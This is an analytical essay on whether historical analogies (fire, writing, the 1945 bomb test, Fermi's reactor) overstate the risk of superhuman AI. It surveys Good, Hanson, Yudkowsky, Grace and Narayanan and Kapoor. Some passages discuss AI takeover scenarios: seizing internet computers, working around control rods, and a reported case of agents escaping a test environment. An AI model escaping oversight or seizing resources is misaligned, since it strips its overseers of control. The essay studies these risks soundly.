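# Do comparisons with fire and other early technologies overstate the risk from superhuman AI?

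## What comparisons with fire are meant to show about AI

Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has petitioned to halt work on superintelligence, defines it slightly more strictly as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* used this definition in September 2026. Two months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

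People trying to judge what superhuman AI would do often compare it with an older technology, such as fire, the printing press, electricity or the atomic bomb. Some want to show that AI could run out of control, some that whoever gets it first will rule the rest, and some that humanity will cope as it has before. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

### Good's argument and the vocabulary it left behind

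I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the central idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Writers often drop that condition, but Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* includes it, in the extract on Bookmate.

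Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that somebody would do so within the twentieth century. An earlier version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), describes the route in more detail. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, they could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, that of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. In a footnote, he explained that by an explosive development he meant one "far faster than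 has ever occurred before in any science".

The dates were wrong, but the argument does not depend on them, and later writers have kept it and defined its terms more precisely. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) distinguished this from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, had modelled an economy in which computers running copies of human brains do skilled work, and found that it might double in size within months. No worker in his model is smarter than a human, so it contains no intelligence explosion. The related term "recursive self-improvement" means AI contributing to the development of more capable AI. It covers everything from a program that helps engineers write code to one that designs its successor with no human involved,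 so anyone using the term has to specify which they mean.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if this period is short and slow if it is long, though people still argue about what a slow takeoff implies, as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) did. A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend on a stated measure, often expressed as the number of years of earlier progress it equals. If scores on a test had risen by 10 points a year and one new system added 100, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. A fast takeoff does not require a discontinuity, because a quantity that doubles every month on a smooth curve grows about four-thousandfold in a year without leaving its trend.

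### The runaway story, premise by premise

The physicist Max Tegmark begins his book *Life 3.0* with a fictional story, which Hanson summarizes in Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. A small team starts an AI whose only task is programming AI systems. Within five hours it has redesigned its software four times and become superhuman at that task. Within three days it is making world-class animated films to earn money. Over several months the team uses it to take over the news media, education, world opinion and then the world, and no other team comes close.

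As an argument, the story has four premises:

1. One invention arrives, distinct enough from what came before that somebody has it and others do not.
2. The invention feeds its own growth.
3. Nobody else can catch up, so that the invention or its holder gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals together.
4. AI is such an invention.

Hanson rejects the first and the third. He sees no reason to expect a single, simple, undiscovered design that makes a computer vastly better at everything, and he observes that technology has mostly improved gradually, with the leading team only modestly ahead. The nearest precedent he can find is when humans acquired general abilities to talk, reason and copy one another, and even then they needed roughly a million years to take over. He also points out that a team that found a fast enough way to grow could stay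 ahead, but that this doesn't show how likely a team is to find one.

The second premise also has opponents. Yudkowsky, who defends the explosion, set out their case and called it "intelligence fizzle". On many problems in computer science, steady gains in performance take exponentially growing amounts of computing. An AI that put effort *w* into improving itself would then gain only log(*w*), and if it reinvested that gain, log(*w* + log(*w*)). With natural logarithms, an effort of 1,000 units yields about 6.91. Reinvesting that raises the yield to about 6.915, and the next round adds almost nothing. Between fizzle and explosion he placed a "combustion" case, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson, in which AIs join the world economy as another kind of worker. Growth speeds up, perhaps a great deal, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of it. Someone who holds this view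 can accept a mild form of the second premise and still deny the third.

A more recent objection concerns existing AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argued that recent gains in coding and mathematics come largely from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Research also requires judging which questions to ask and when to abandon an approach, and he saw little sign that a closed loop of AI systems would supply that judgment. He compared such a loop to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker, a process that feeds itself as fire does but produces noise.

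Critics who argue from history object most strongly to the fourth premise. They hold that no earlier invention fits the first three premises together, and infer that AI probably will not either. Their opponents can accept the history and reject the inference. The objection only partly applies to people who fear fast growth without a jump, or without a single winner, because they need neither the first premise nor the third.

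The programmer Maciej Ceglowski, a critic of the whole idea, divided the argument differently in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He listed six premises a believer must accept: that thinking minds exist, that brains are ordinary matter, that many kinds of mind are possible with no law capping them at the human level, that computers can still get much smaller and faster, that an artificial mind would work at electronic speed, and that it would want to improve itself. All six concern whether a machine could reach superhuman intelligence. A reader could accept them all and still have no reason to think that the first machine to do so would have no rivals.

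### What people use the fire image for

No standard text seems to argue the alarming version of the story from fire itself. Writers who want an image of something that can't be stopped once it starts tend to use explosives or nuclear reactions. Salvaggio describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "seed AI" as the catalyst for a powder keg. Yudkowsky used an early nuclear reactor as an illustration, but said in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy. Images of ignition bear only on the second premise, since a forest fire feeds its own growth but has no owner and gives nobody control over neighbouring land.

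The third premise needs a different comparison, in which the first group to hold a technology pulls ahead of everyone without it. That story could easily be told about a tribe with fire, but in practice authors compare AI to weapons or make no comparison. Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks called superintelligence the "most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb", as The Week's *Could artificial superintelligence spell the end of humanity?* reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told readers in September 2026 that controllable superintelligence would concentrate power in a tiny handful of people to an unprecedented degree. His remarks quoted by CBS News include no historical parallel.

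Comparisons with fire itself are mostly meant to reassure. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, called AI "more profound than electricity or fire" at Davos in January 2018 and added that people must learn to harness the benefits of any technology while minimising its downsides. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) presented him as an optimist. He was more guarded at a Google town hall the same year, where he said that fire kills people too and that, although people had learned to harness it, the importance of AI was a reason to be concerned about AI (reprinted in Fortune, 2023). The economist Cowen (2023) also cites fire as something people were right to go ahead with.

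Tegmark draws a warning from the same history. People invented fire, he writes in a passage that Hanson quotes, messed up repeatedly, and then invented the fire extinguisher, the fire exit, the fire alarm and the fire department. That method works while each accident does limited harm. Once a single accident could outweigh all the benefits, he argues, society has to prevent the first one. Hanson saw no general trend towards technologies that need this kind of foresight, thought that excessive precaution had arguably killed nuclear power, and objected that Tegmark was treating AI as a huge outlier without enough argument. Hanson is right that the outlier claim needs its own defence, but his objection does not refute Tegmark's narrower point that a long record of mistakes people recovered from gives little information about a mistake they could not recover from. The history of fire cannot show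 whether AI makes such mistakes possible.

### The bomb test and the atmosphere

Ceglowski opened his talk with a case in which people literally feared runaway ignition. In 1945, as American physicists prepared to test the first atomic bomb, they had to consider whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) traces the worry to 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb could make hydrogen in air and water fuse into helium, releasing energy that would set off more fusion. Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project, said that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than running the risk, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, later said that he had not believed the idea "from the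 first minute". He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the physics in a report of August 1946, a year after the test. They compared how fast heated air would gain and lose energy, because the reaction can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Fusing nitrogen nuclei would release up to 17.7 million electronvolts per reaction. Most of the loss would come from hot electrons radiating energy, which would escape through the transparent air instead of keeping the surroundings hot. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate about as high as the size of the nuclei allows. Even at that rate, they found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted by Inside Science.

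They did not claim complete certainty, and their report ends by calling further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence thin. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated what a self-spreading detonation would require. They found that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of about 20 million megatons, even if the water held twenty times its actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

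The physicists settled the matter with a body of theory that everyone involved accepted. They used it to work out which quantities mattered, Bethe used it to find the faulty steps in a colleague's work, and where a number was missing they could assume the worst possible value and carry on. For AI, the corresponding quantity would be the return on intelligence, meaning how much better a designer's creations become when the designer gets a little smarter. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, thinks the key issue is whether a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Nobody has a law that gives the answer, or an agreed worst case to use instead. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that researchers had no strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI, and he hoped only for answers to larger and less exact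 questions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Max Tegmark*, Tegmark similarly contrasted AI, as engineering by trial, with the laws of gravitation that let people aim a rocket.

Measurement can fill some of the gap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that benchmark scores at the AI company Anthropic had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. As Salvaggio notes, METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to the figure. The figure also describes only past progress, whereas the physicists could make calculations for temperatures that no one had yet produced on Earth.

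This limits what either side can conclude from the story of the atmosphere. The physicists dismissed the danger because their calculations showed a margin of safety, not because ordinary fires had never ignited the sky. Nobody can apply their conclusion to AI without doing comparable calculations. Nor does the lack of such calculations show that the danger is real, since not knowing the return on intelligence leaves both a fizzle and an explosion possible.

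### What follows when a comparison fails

Suppose someone argues that fire made its first users masters of their neighbours, that AI resembles fire, and that AI will therefore make its first owners masters of the world. If archaeologists then show that fire did not give its first users such power, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true for some other reason. Good did not base his argument for an intelligence explosion on any earlier invention, so rejecting the comparison with fire does not weaken it. A critic has to refute one of its steps, for example by showing that each improvement in machine design makes the next one harder to find. Likewise, if mistakes with AI turn out to be harder to recover from than mistakes with fire, Pichai's comparison is no longer reassuring, but that does not show that a catastrophe will follow.

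The historical critics can make a better argument than the failed analogy by treating past inventions as a reference class, the set of earlier cases from which one forecasts a new one. A long run of inventions that never let one group outrun all others is evidence that the next one won't either. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for such forecasts, a hundred inventions without such an outcome would put the chance for the next at about 1 in 102. That figure holds only if AI belongs in the class, which Good's successors dispute because none of the earlier inventions could itself invent.

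## The critics' case that no single invention has let one group outrun the rest

The record of past inventions is weak evidence about AI on its own, but the critics also explain why none of them let one group outrun the rest. They argue that ideas spread, that tools improve when many people use them, and that institutions take decades to absorb anything new. The first two would keep any group from jumping ahead, and the third would keep a group that had already done so from turning its lead into power.

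### Why a takeover would need a jump

Katja Grace, who later led the research project AI Impacts, made the case in a short 2009 essay, "How far can AI jump?". She had just been to the Singularity Summit, whose organisers feared that a superintelligence would emerge quickly and destroy everything people care about. Her essay asked only whether one AI could outgrow everyone else. She left for a separate essay the question of whether such a machine would have the wrong values.

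Grace accepts that the feedback in Good's argument exists. People already use concepts and tools to come up with better ones, and she sees no fundamental difference when an AI alters its own design. But feedback is common, so its presence does not show how large it will become. A takeover would require enough feedback for one machine to permanently overtake the rest of the world economy.

A group could get that far ahead by making one large advance, or by growing slightly faster than everyone else for a very long time. A project that began with a millionth of the world's output and grew 5% a year, while everyone else grew 4%, would need more than 1,400 years to match the rest of the world. Grace argues that nobody stays ahead that long by luck. Something must keep the project ahead, and an innovation that does so for long enough, while nobody else has anything close, is itself a very large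 advance. She concludes that AI could help a small group take over only through such an advance.

This step is weaker if everything grows fast. If the same project doubled every month while its rivals doubled every two, it would match all of them combined in about 40 months without any sudden advance. Grace could answer that the faster growth rate is itself the sudden advance, and that 40 months is a long time to keep the cause of that growth secret.

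She then states that no human invention has produced a jump of the required size. She offers no survey to support this, but she considers the nearest exception. Humans have mostly taken over the worlds of other species, which she attributes to species sharing almost none of the relevant information, so other animals could not pick up what people had learned. Within human society information spreads, which makes it hard for anyone to get far ahead. Incompatible ways of working sometimes slow the spread between groups, but so far they have never opened a permanent gap.

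### The inventor of writing

Grace illustrates how a forecast of takeover can go wrong by imagining someone predicting the effects of writing before it exists. The forecaster reasons that whoever invents writing will have a superhuman memory, store all the knowledge in the world, use it to produce more, and end up knowing so much that they take over everything.

The forecaster was right that writing would give people an enormous store of knowledge and that they would use it to make more, but wrong about who would benefit. An inventor who kept writing secret could store only what one person had time to write down, while people who shared a writing system could read what everyone else wrote and would soon have far more recorded knowledge. Grace thinks the same goes for most technology. If nobody had ever shared information, each person would start life knowing less than a cave dweller and end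 it knowing hardly more.

A secretive AI project would face a similar disadvantage. Only its own work would improve its tools, so it would probably grow more slowly than the rest of the economy combined. The project could still read what outsiders publish and withhold only its own discoveries. Grace replies that software in particular improves through use, and a project that hides its software has few users.

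Critics use writing as an example of an invention that was a large jump but would have given its inventor little power if hoarded. Writing is worth little to someone who has nobody else to read, and the argument applies to AI only as far as AI is similar. An AI developer has two options that the inventor of writing lacked. With enough computers, the developer can run many copies of one AI, and the copies could use and improve each other's work in private. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay critical of a later version of the historical argument, gives the hypothetical example of a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann collaborating at machine speed. The developer can also sell access to an AI while keeping its design secret, and so learn from millions of users without giving the tool away.

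Grace disputes that AI would arrive in a single jump. Human-level AI would be far beyond what existed in 2009, but people could reach it gradually. An AI that could improve itself without limit would probably come after weaker ones that improve themselves a little, so the whole field would already be moving fast and rivals would be close behind. Like Hanson, she had heard no good reason to expect a single discovery to produce intelligence all at once.

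She concedes that an AI that needed only a few days to become as productive as the rest of the world combined could probably block other research, however close its rivals were. She had seen no good evidence that this would happen, but her conclusion still depends on how long a head start lasts compared with how fast the leader grows.

### A firm that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson had put a similar challenge to Yudkowsky the year before, in a debate about "foom", their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson starts from tools that people use to improve other tools. A better lathe, for example, cuts better screws, which go into a better lathe. Now and then such a loop sets off what he calls a storm of mutual improvement. Most of these storms soon end, and he counts no more than three in human history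 that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate for a long time.

He then imagines a company, UberTool, and asks the reader to judge its business plan as an investor would. UberTool has picked a set of tools that improve one another unusually well. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and secretly use each generation of tools to build the next. When it emerges from secrecy, its costs will be so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

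The nearest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart never claimed he would take over the world, but he had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team and years to pursue his plan. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could see, their tools had not made them radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

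Hanson doubts that Engelbart lacked some key idea. Even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer, Hanson argues, it would probably have made little difference, because a tool also needs "thousands of small insights" that usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Small teams have sometimes gained sudden power, but Hanson could not recall one that got it by using tools to improve tools. His reason for denying that one team could jump ahead this way would apply to any complicated technology.

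Yudkowsky's answer relied on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this helped to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's case is consistent with that explanation. If his tools hardly helped his team to make better tools, we can infer little from his failure about a team whose tools help a great deal. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to dismiss. It fails only if an AI could produce thousands of them on its own, and in 2008 Hanson saw no reason to think that AIs would build on their own advantages better than human teams do.

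Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what determines how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. Hanson said that leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial design choices or when each win makes the next one easier, and shrink when competitors can copy one another, need one another's products or build to common standards. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less unequal results, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added others. For example, an AI could take over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs, leaving rivals without the machines they would need to run a leaked design.

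Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he estimated that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Both thought machine intelligence would probably appear within a century. Hanson took past changes in the world's growth rate to suggest that the next one would make the economy double every week to month, but he expected that growth to be widely spread rather than concentrated in one place.

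In 2017 Hanson described what a takeover by one AI project would require. The project starts with resources that are tiny by world standards. Either the team finds an innovation in its AI's design that improves the AI so much that together they quickly find several more, or the system reaches a size at which its abilities grow out of proportion. Everyone else, including other AI teams, improves much less in the meantime. Within hours to months, the project becomes better than the rest of the world put together at some key task, which might be innovation or stealing resources while preventing others from stealing them back. Hanson stressed that a person can expect machines far smarter than people, expect them soon, and expect the whole economy to speed up, without believing this scenario.

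If no single project can outrun the rest, he argued, society can handle a rogue AI much as it handles a rogue organisation. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. He admitted that these methods sometimes fail, as in wars and revolutions. The comparison is most reassuring about one bad system among many good ones. It is less reassuring if most AI systems share the same fault, because the systems that should restrain a rogue would be faulty too.

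### How lumpy innovation has been

Much of this case depends on whether innovation comes in small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson called progress "lumpy" when it arrives in a few large chunks, and offered two measures of lumpiness. The first was citations, where the most cited papers account for a relatively small fraction of the total, and the pattern is about the same in every academic field. The second was the performance of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800, which follows a fairly smooth curve with no jump that makes up much of the total. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, looked like a lump, but thought it was in line with the previous 70 years of computing.

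Citations are a poor guide here because they measure how much attention researchers pay to a paper, and two papers with equal citations may differ enormously in what they allow a machine to do. Hanson himself acknowledged that lumpiness might vary between fields in some more fundamental sense. The locomotive record is better evidence because it measures performance, but it covers only one technology, and locomotives were not used to design later locomotives.

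Lumpiness also affects when people should prepare. Suppose superhuman AI is two centuries away on average. If a single discovery will bring it suddenly, the chance is about 1 in 200 each year, starting now, and Hanson agreed that precautions would then make sense immediately. If it will come from thousands of small gains, people will see it approaching and can wait until they have real systems to study. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war. *Foom update* (Hanson, 2022) uses cars and international courts to make the same point.

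In 2019 he also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and his advice to wait relied on that as well as on smooth progress. Even smooth progress, if it is fast, leaves little time between the first clear warning and the moment people need to act. He said his view of intelligence would change if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance and, in particular, evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

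### Slow adoption and the time it leaves

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that a sudden advance in the laboratory might still change little outside it for years. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean minor. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

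The critics divide the path from discovery to social change into four stages. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank talk, gives an example of each. Invention yields a new method, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as an AI code editor. In early adoption, individuals use the product, for example to create simple apps. The last stage is adaptation, such as extreme personalisation. Adoption and adaptation together make up diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, states and daily life.

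Each stage has its own speed limit. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes one for products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to fail in real conditions before they can learn from the failures. Developers must wait for that data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Benchmark scores can hide this problem because, as *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, points out, the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble the complex work that professionals do. The later stages depend on whole institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous costs.

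Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay cited a study from August 2024 as evidence on AI itself. The study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. It also reported that generative AI had spread faster than personal computers, reaching 40% of adults within two years, while personal computers reached 20% within three years of going on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a personal computer cost far more, and that hours of use matter as well as numbers of users. They thought generative AI might, on some measures, be spreading more slowly than personal computers did.

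In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. They also report that this use rose dramatically with GPT-5, which chooses between models automatically. This weakens the example, because it suggests people had been slow to use the better models partly because they had to select them from a menu. A company can remove that barrier in a day, whereas rewriting the rules of medicine or air traffic control takes longer.

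These critics infer from slow diffusion that society will have time to respond. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so individuals, firms and governments get many chances to shape the result. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to adapt quickly to effects that nobody foresaw. As for the runaway story, they deny that a jump in AI capability brings power, at least right away. They also reject a fast takeoff, but their argument from diffusion does not depend on smooth progress in the laboratory. They wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

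### Replies to the argument from slow diffusion

Some critics accept the slow timetable but dispute the conclusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But it objects to inferring from gradual effects that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. It argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and does not show what AI will have become in 50 years. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual path to systems that can replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor have partly agreed, writing in the guide that in an ideal world "AI as Technology" would have been a better title.

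These replies do little to show that one group could outrun the rest. A transformation that takes decades may leave the world unrecognisable, but it also gives rivals time to catch up.

The choice of reference class is a more serious difficulty. Like Good's successors, *AI is Not Normal Technology* sets AI apart from electricity because AI can do the thinking itself. The essay adds that many failed predictions of upheaval don't prove that upheaval will never come. If they did, nobody could ever expect a change larger than those already seen. That is right, but a forecaster who uses the record only as a starting point, and adjusts for what is new about AI, isn't treating it as proof.

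Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI, because new tools add to the ability of the people who use them. Their critic offers chess as a counterexample. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, argued for about two decades that a person with a computer could beat the strongest computer playing alone, but since around 2013 the person has added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, where they think speed decides the outcome. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, where they think speed is not decisive.

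*AI is Not Normal Technology* treats both predictions as already false or soon to be. It also points to working out the shapes of proteins, where speed was not the obstacle either. Accuracy had stalled at about 40% until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The protein example has little to do with elections. The prediction about persuasion does matter for a takeover, because someone whose AI could talk people into acting against their own interests would not have to wait for institutions to adopt it.

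The argument from slow diffusion also doesn't cover misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological threats. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about these threats. In a May 2026 reply in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they said they had never relied on slow diffusion there, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. For misuse they rely on the balance between attack and defence, which they want governments to improve. They also think that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced AI within months. This supports Grace's claim that ideas leak, but it means that dangerous abilities leak too.

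Slow diffusion therefore limits power that depends on approval from customers, employers and regulators. In 2017, Hanson described two routes to dominance, theft and innovation. Slow diffusion does not block theft, but it could slow a project that grows by innovating if the project has to earn money or test its products in the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more cautious about recursive self-improvement. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario built on the expectation that superintelligence is near, was surprised that they had barely discussed AI improving itself. They answered in their September 2025 guide that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. In a footnote,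 they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

By July 2026 the exception had become part of the main claim. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement". He still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. An August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their own writing, maintains that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. So Narayanan and Kapoor do not think the exception applies yet. But the history of electricity cannot show whether it ever will, which is the point that people who fear an intelligence explosion dispute most.

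### The argument in popular debate

In a debate recorded in late 2026, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan, who is not a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, said he expects recursive self-improvement within a year and thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human. But he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", according to Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He argues that AI is a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that the market will keep any one AI from taking control of the future. Like Hanson, who relies on competition and law, he denies that a jump in capability brings power. However, Hanson said in 2019 that the probability of the foom scenario was not zero, and competition gives no reason to go lower than he did, because the firms that markets restrained in the past were not smarter than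 all their customers.

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, makes a different argument in Yascha Mounk's 2026 interview, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist, but he calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people take seriously mainly because of science fiction and films. He likens it to the chance that aliens land tomorrow, and contrasts it with biological and nuclear war, which he says people really understand. Mounk challenged him with a recent incident in which AI agents coordinated with one another and escaped a controlled test environment to look for answers online, but Kaplan did not think it was a reason to worry about extinction.

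In his remarks about science fiction, he challenges only the evidence that AI could jump ahead, on the ground that a familiar story can make an event seem more likely than it is. He does not deny there that such a jump could happen or that it would bring power. His warning is fair to anyone who fears AI because of a film, but it does not weaken Good's argument, which does not depend on such a story.

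## The reply that AI could cross a threshold earlier inventions did not

One reply to the critics is that some processes have a threshold, and how they behave below it is a poor guide to how they behave above it. If invention is such a process, a long history without a runaway may only mean that nobody has crossed the threshold yet. Yudkowsky has defended this reply since his 2008 debate with Hanson. AI could cross a threshold in several ways, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

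### The reactor in the rackets court

Yudkowsky begins with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The course of the reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to.

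Suppose one neutron enters a pile of uranium in which *k* is below 1. It leads to *k* neutrons in the next generation and *k*² in the one after that, and the total over all generations is 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* at 0.9 the total is 10, at 0.99 it is 100, and at 0.999 it is 1,000. At 1.001 the total grows without limit. Piles just below and just above the threshold can look alike at first. After 1,000 generations, a pile with *k* at 0.999 has produced about 630 neutrons and one with *k* at 1.001 about 1,700. After 10,000 generations, the first has almost stopped at 1,000 and the second has passed 20 million.

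Fermi's team raised *k* by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. The count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, an increase of about 16,000-fold if the rate held throughout.

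Yudkowsky puts *k* for this pile at 1.0006, and his figures mostly fit together. About 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. Without them *k* would have been 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946, which is below the threshold of 1, as he says. At 0.06% growth per generation, the neutron count takes about 1,155 generations to double, so a doubling time of two minutes implies an average generation of about a tenth of a second. That is long for neutrons, because the late ones arrive many seconds after the fission and raise the average.

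His last figure is less reliable. He writes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. That would require each generation to last less than a ten-thousandth of a second. In graphite piles like Fermi's, a generation typically lasts closer to a thousandth, which would make the doubling time about one second. Either rate would have been far too fast for people moving rods by hand.

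The example seriously weakens the argument that AI will not run away because earlier inventions did not. An observer who knew nothing about uranium and only watched the neutron count would have seen it level off after each earlier pull of the control rod, and would have expected the same after the last one. Fermi expected otherwise because he had calculated that the pile would cross the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. Similarly, a history of inventions that each helped people make further inventions, but never ran away, is what one would expect both from a process just short of a threshold and from a process with no threshold.

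Delays like that of the late neutrons matter for AI too. Yudkowsky's "combustion" case, in which AI speeds up the economy without an explosion, rests on the fact that world output has grown roughly exponentially for decades. By loose analogy, the economy's *k* is already slightly above 1. On this view, human invention has long sustained itself, but slowly, because each round has to wait for people to grow up, study and build factories. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory. So he is claiming that AI could remove the delays from a loop that already exists.

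The arithmetic proves that when a process feeds itself, a tiny change in the cause can turn a bounded effect into an unbounded one, at least until the fuel runs out or somebody intervenes, but not that AI research is near such a point. Research also may not have a steady *k*. In a small pile, *k* stays about the same while the neutrons multiply, but each discovery in research may use up an easy one and leave harder ones. Growth equations for AI research are meant to account for this possibility. Yudkowsky points out that AI is more worrying than uranium in one way, because a pile does not resist when someone inserts a rod, while an AI with goals of its own might work around whatever people used to slow it down.

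### A missing part, spare computers and copies

Ability can jump even without feedback. If a machine needs several parts and barely works when any one is missing, years of progress on the others will hardly improve its performance until the last part is in place. Suppose a system's ability is the product of five components, each rated from 0 to 1, and four are at 1 while the fifth is at 0.01. The system performs at 1% of its potential, and raising the fifth component to 1 makes it a hundred times better. If its ability were the average of the five, the same change would improve it by only about a quarter.

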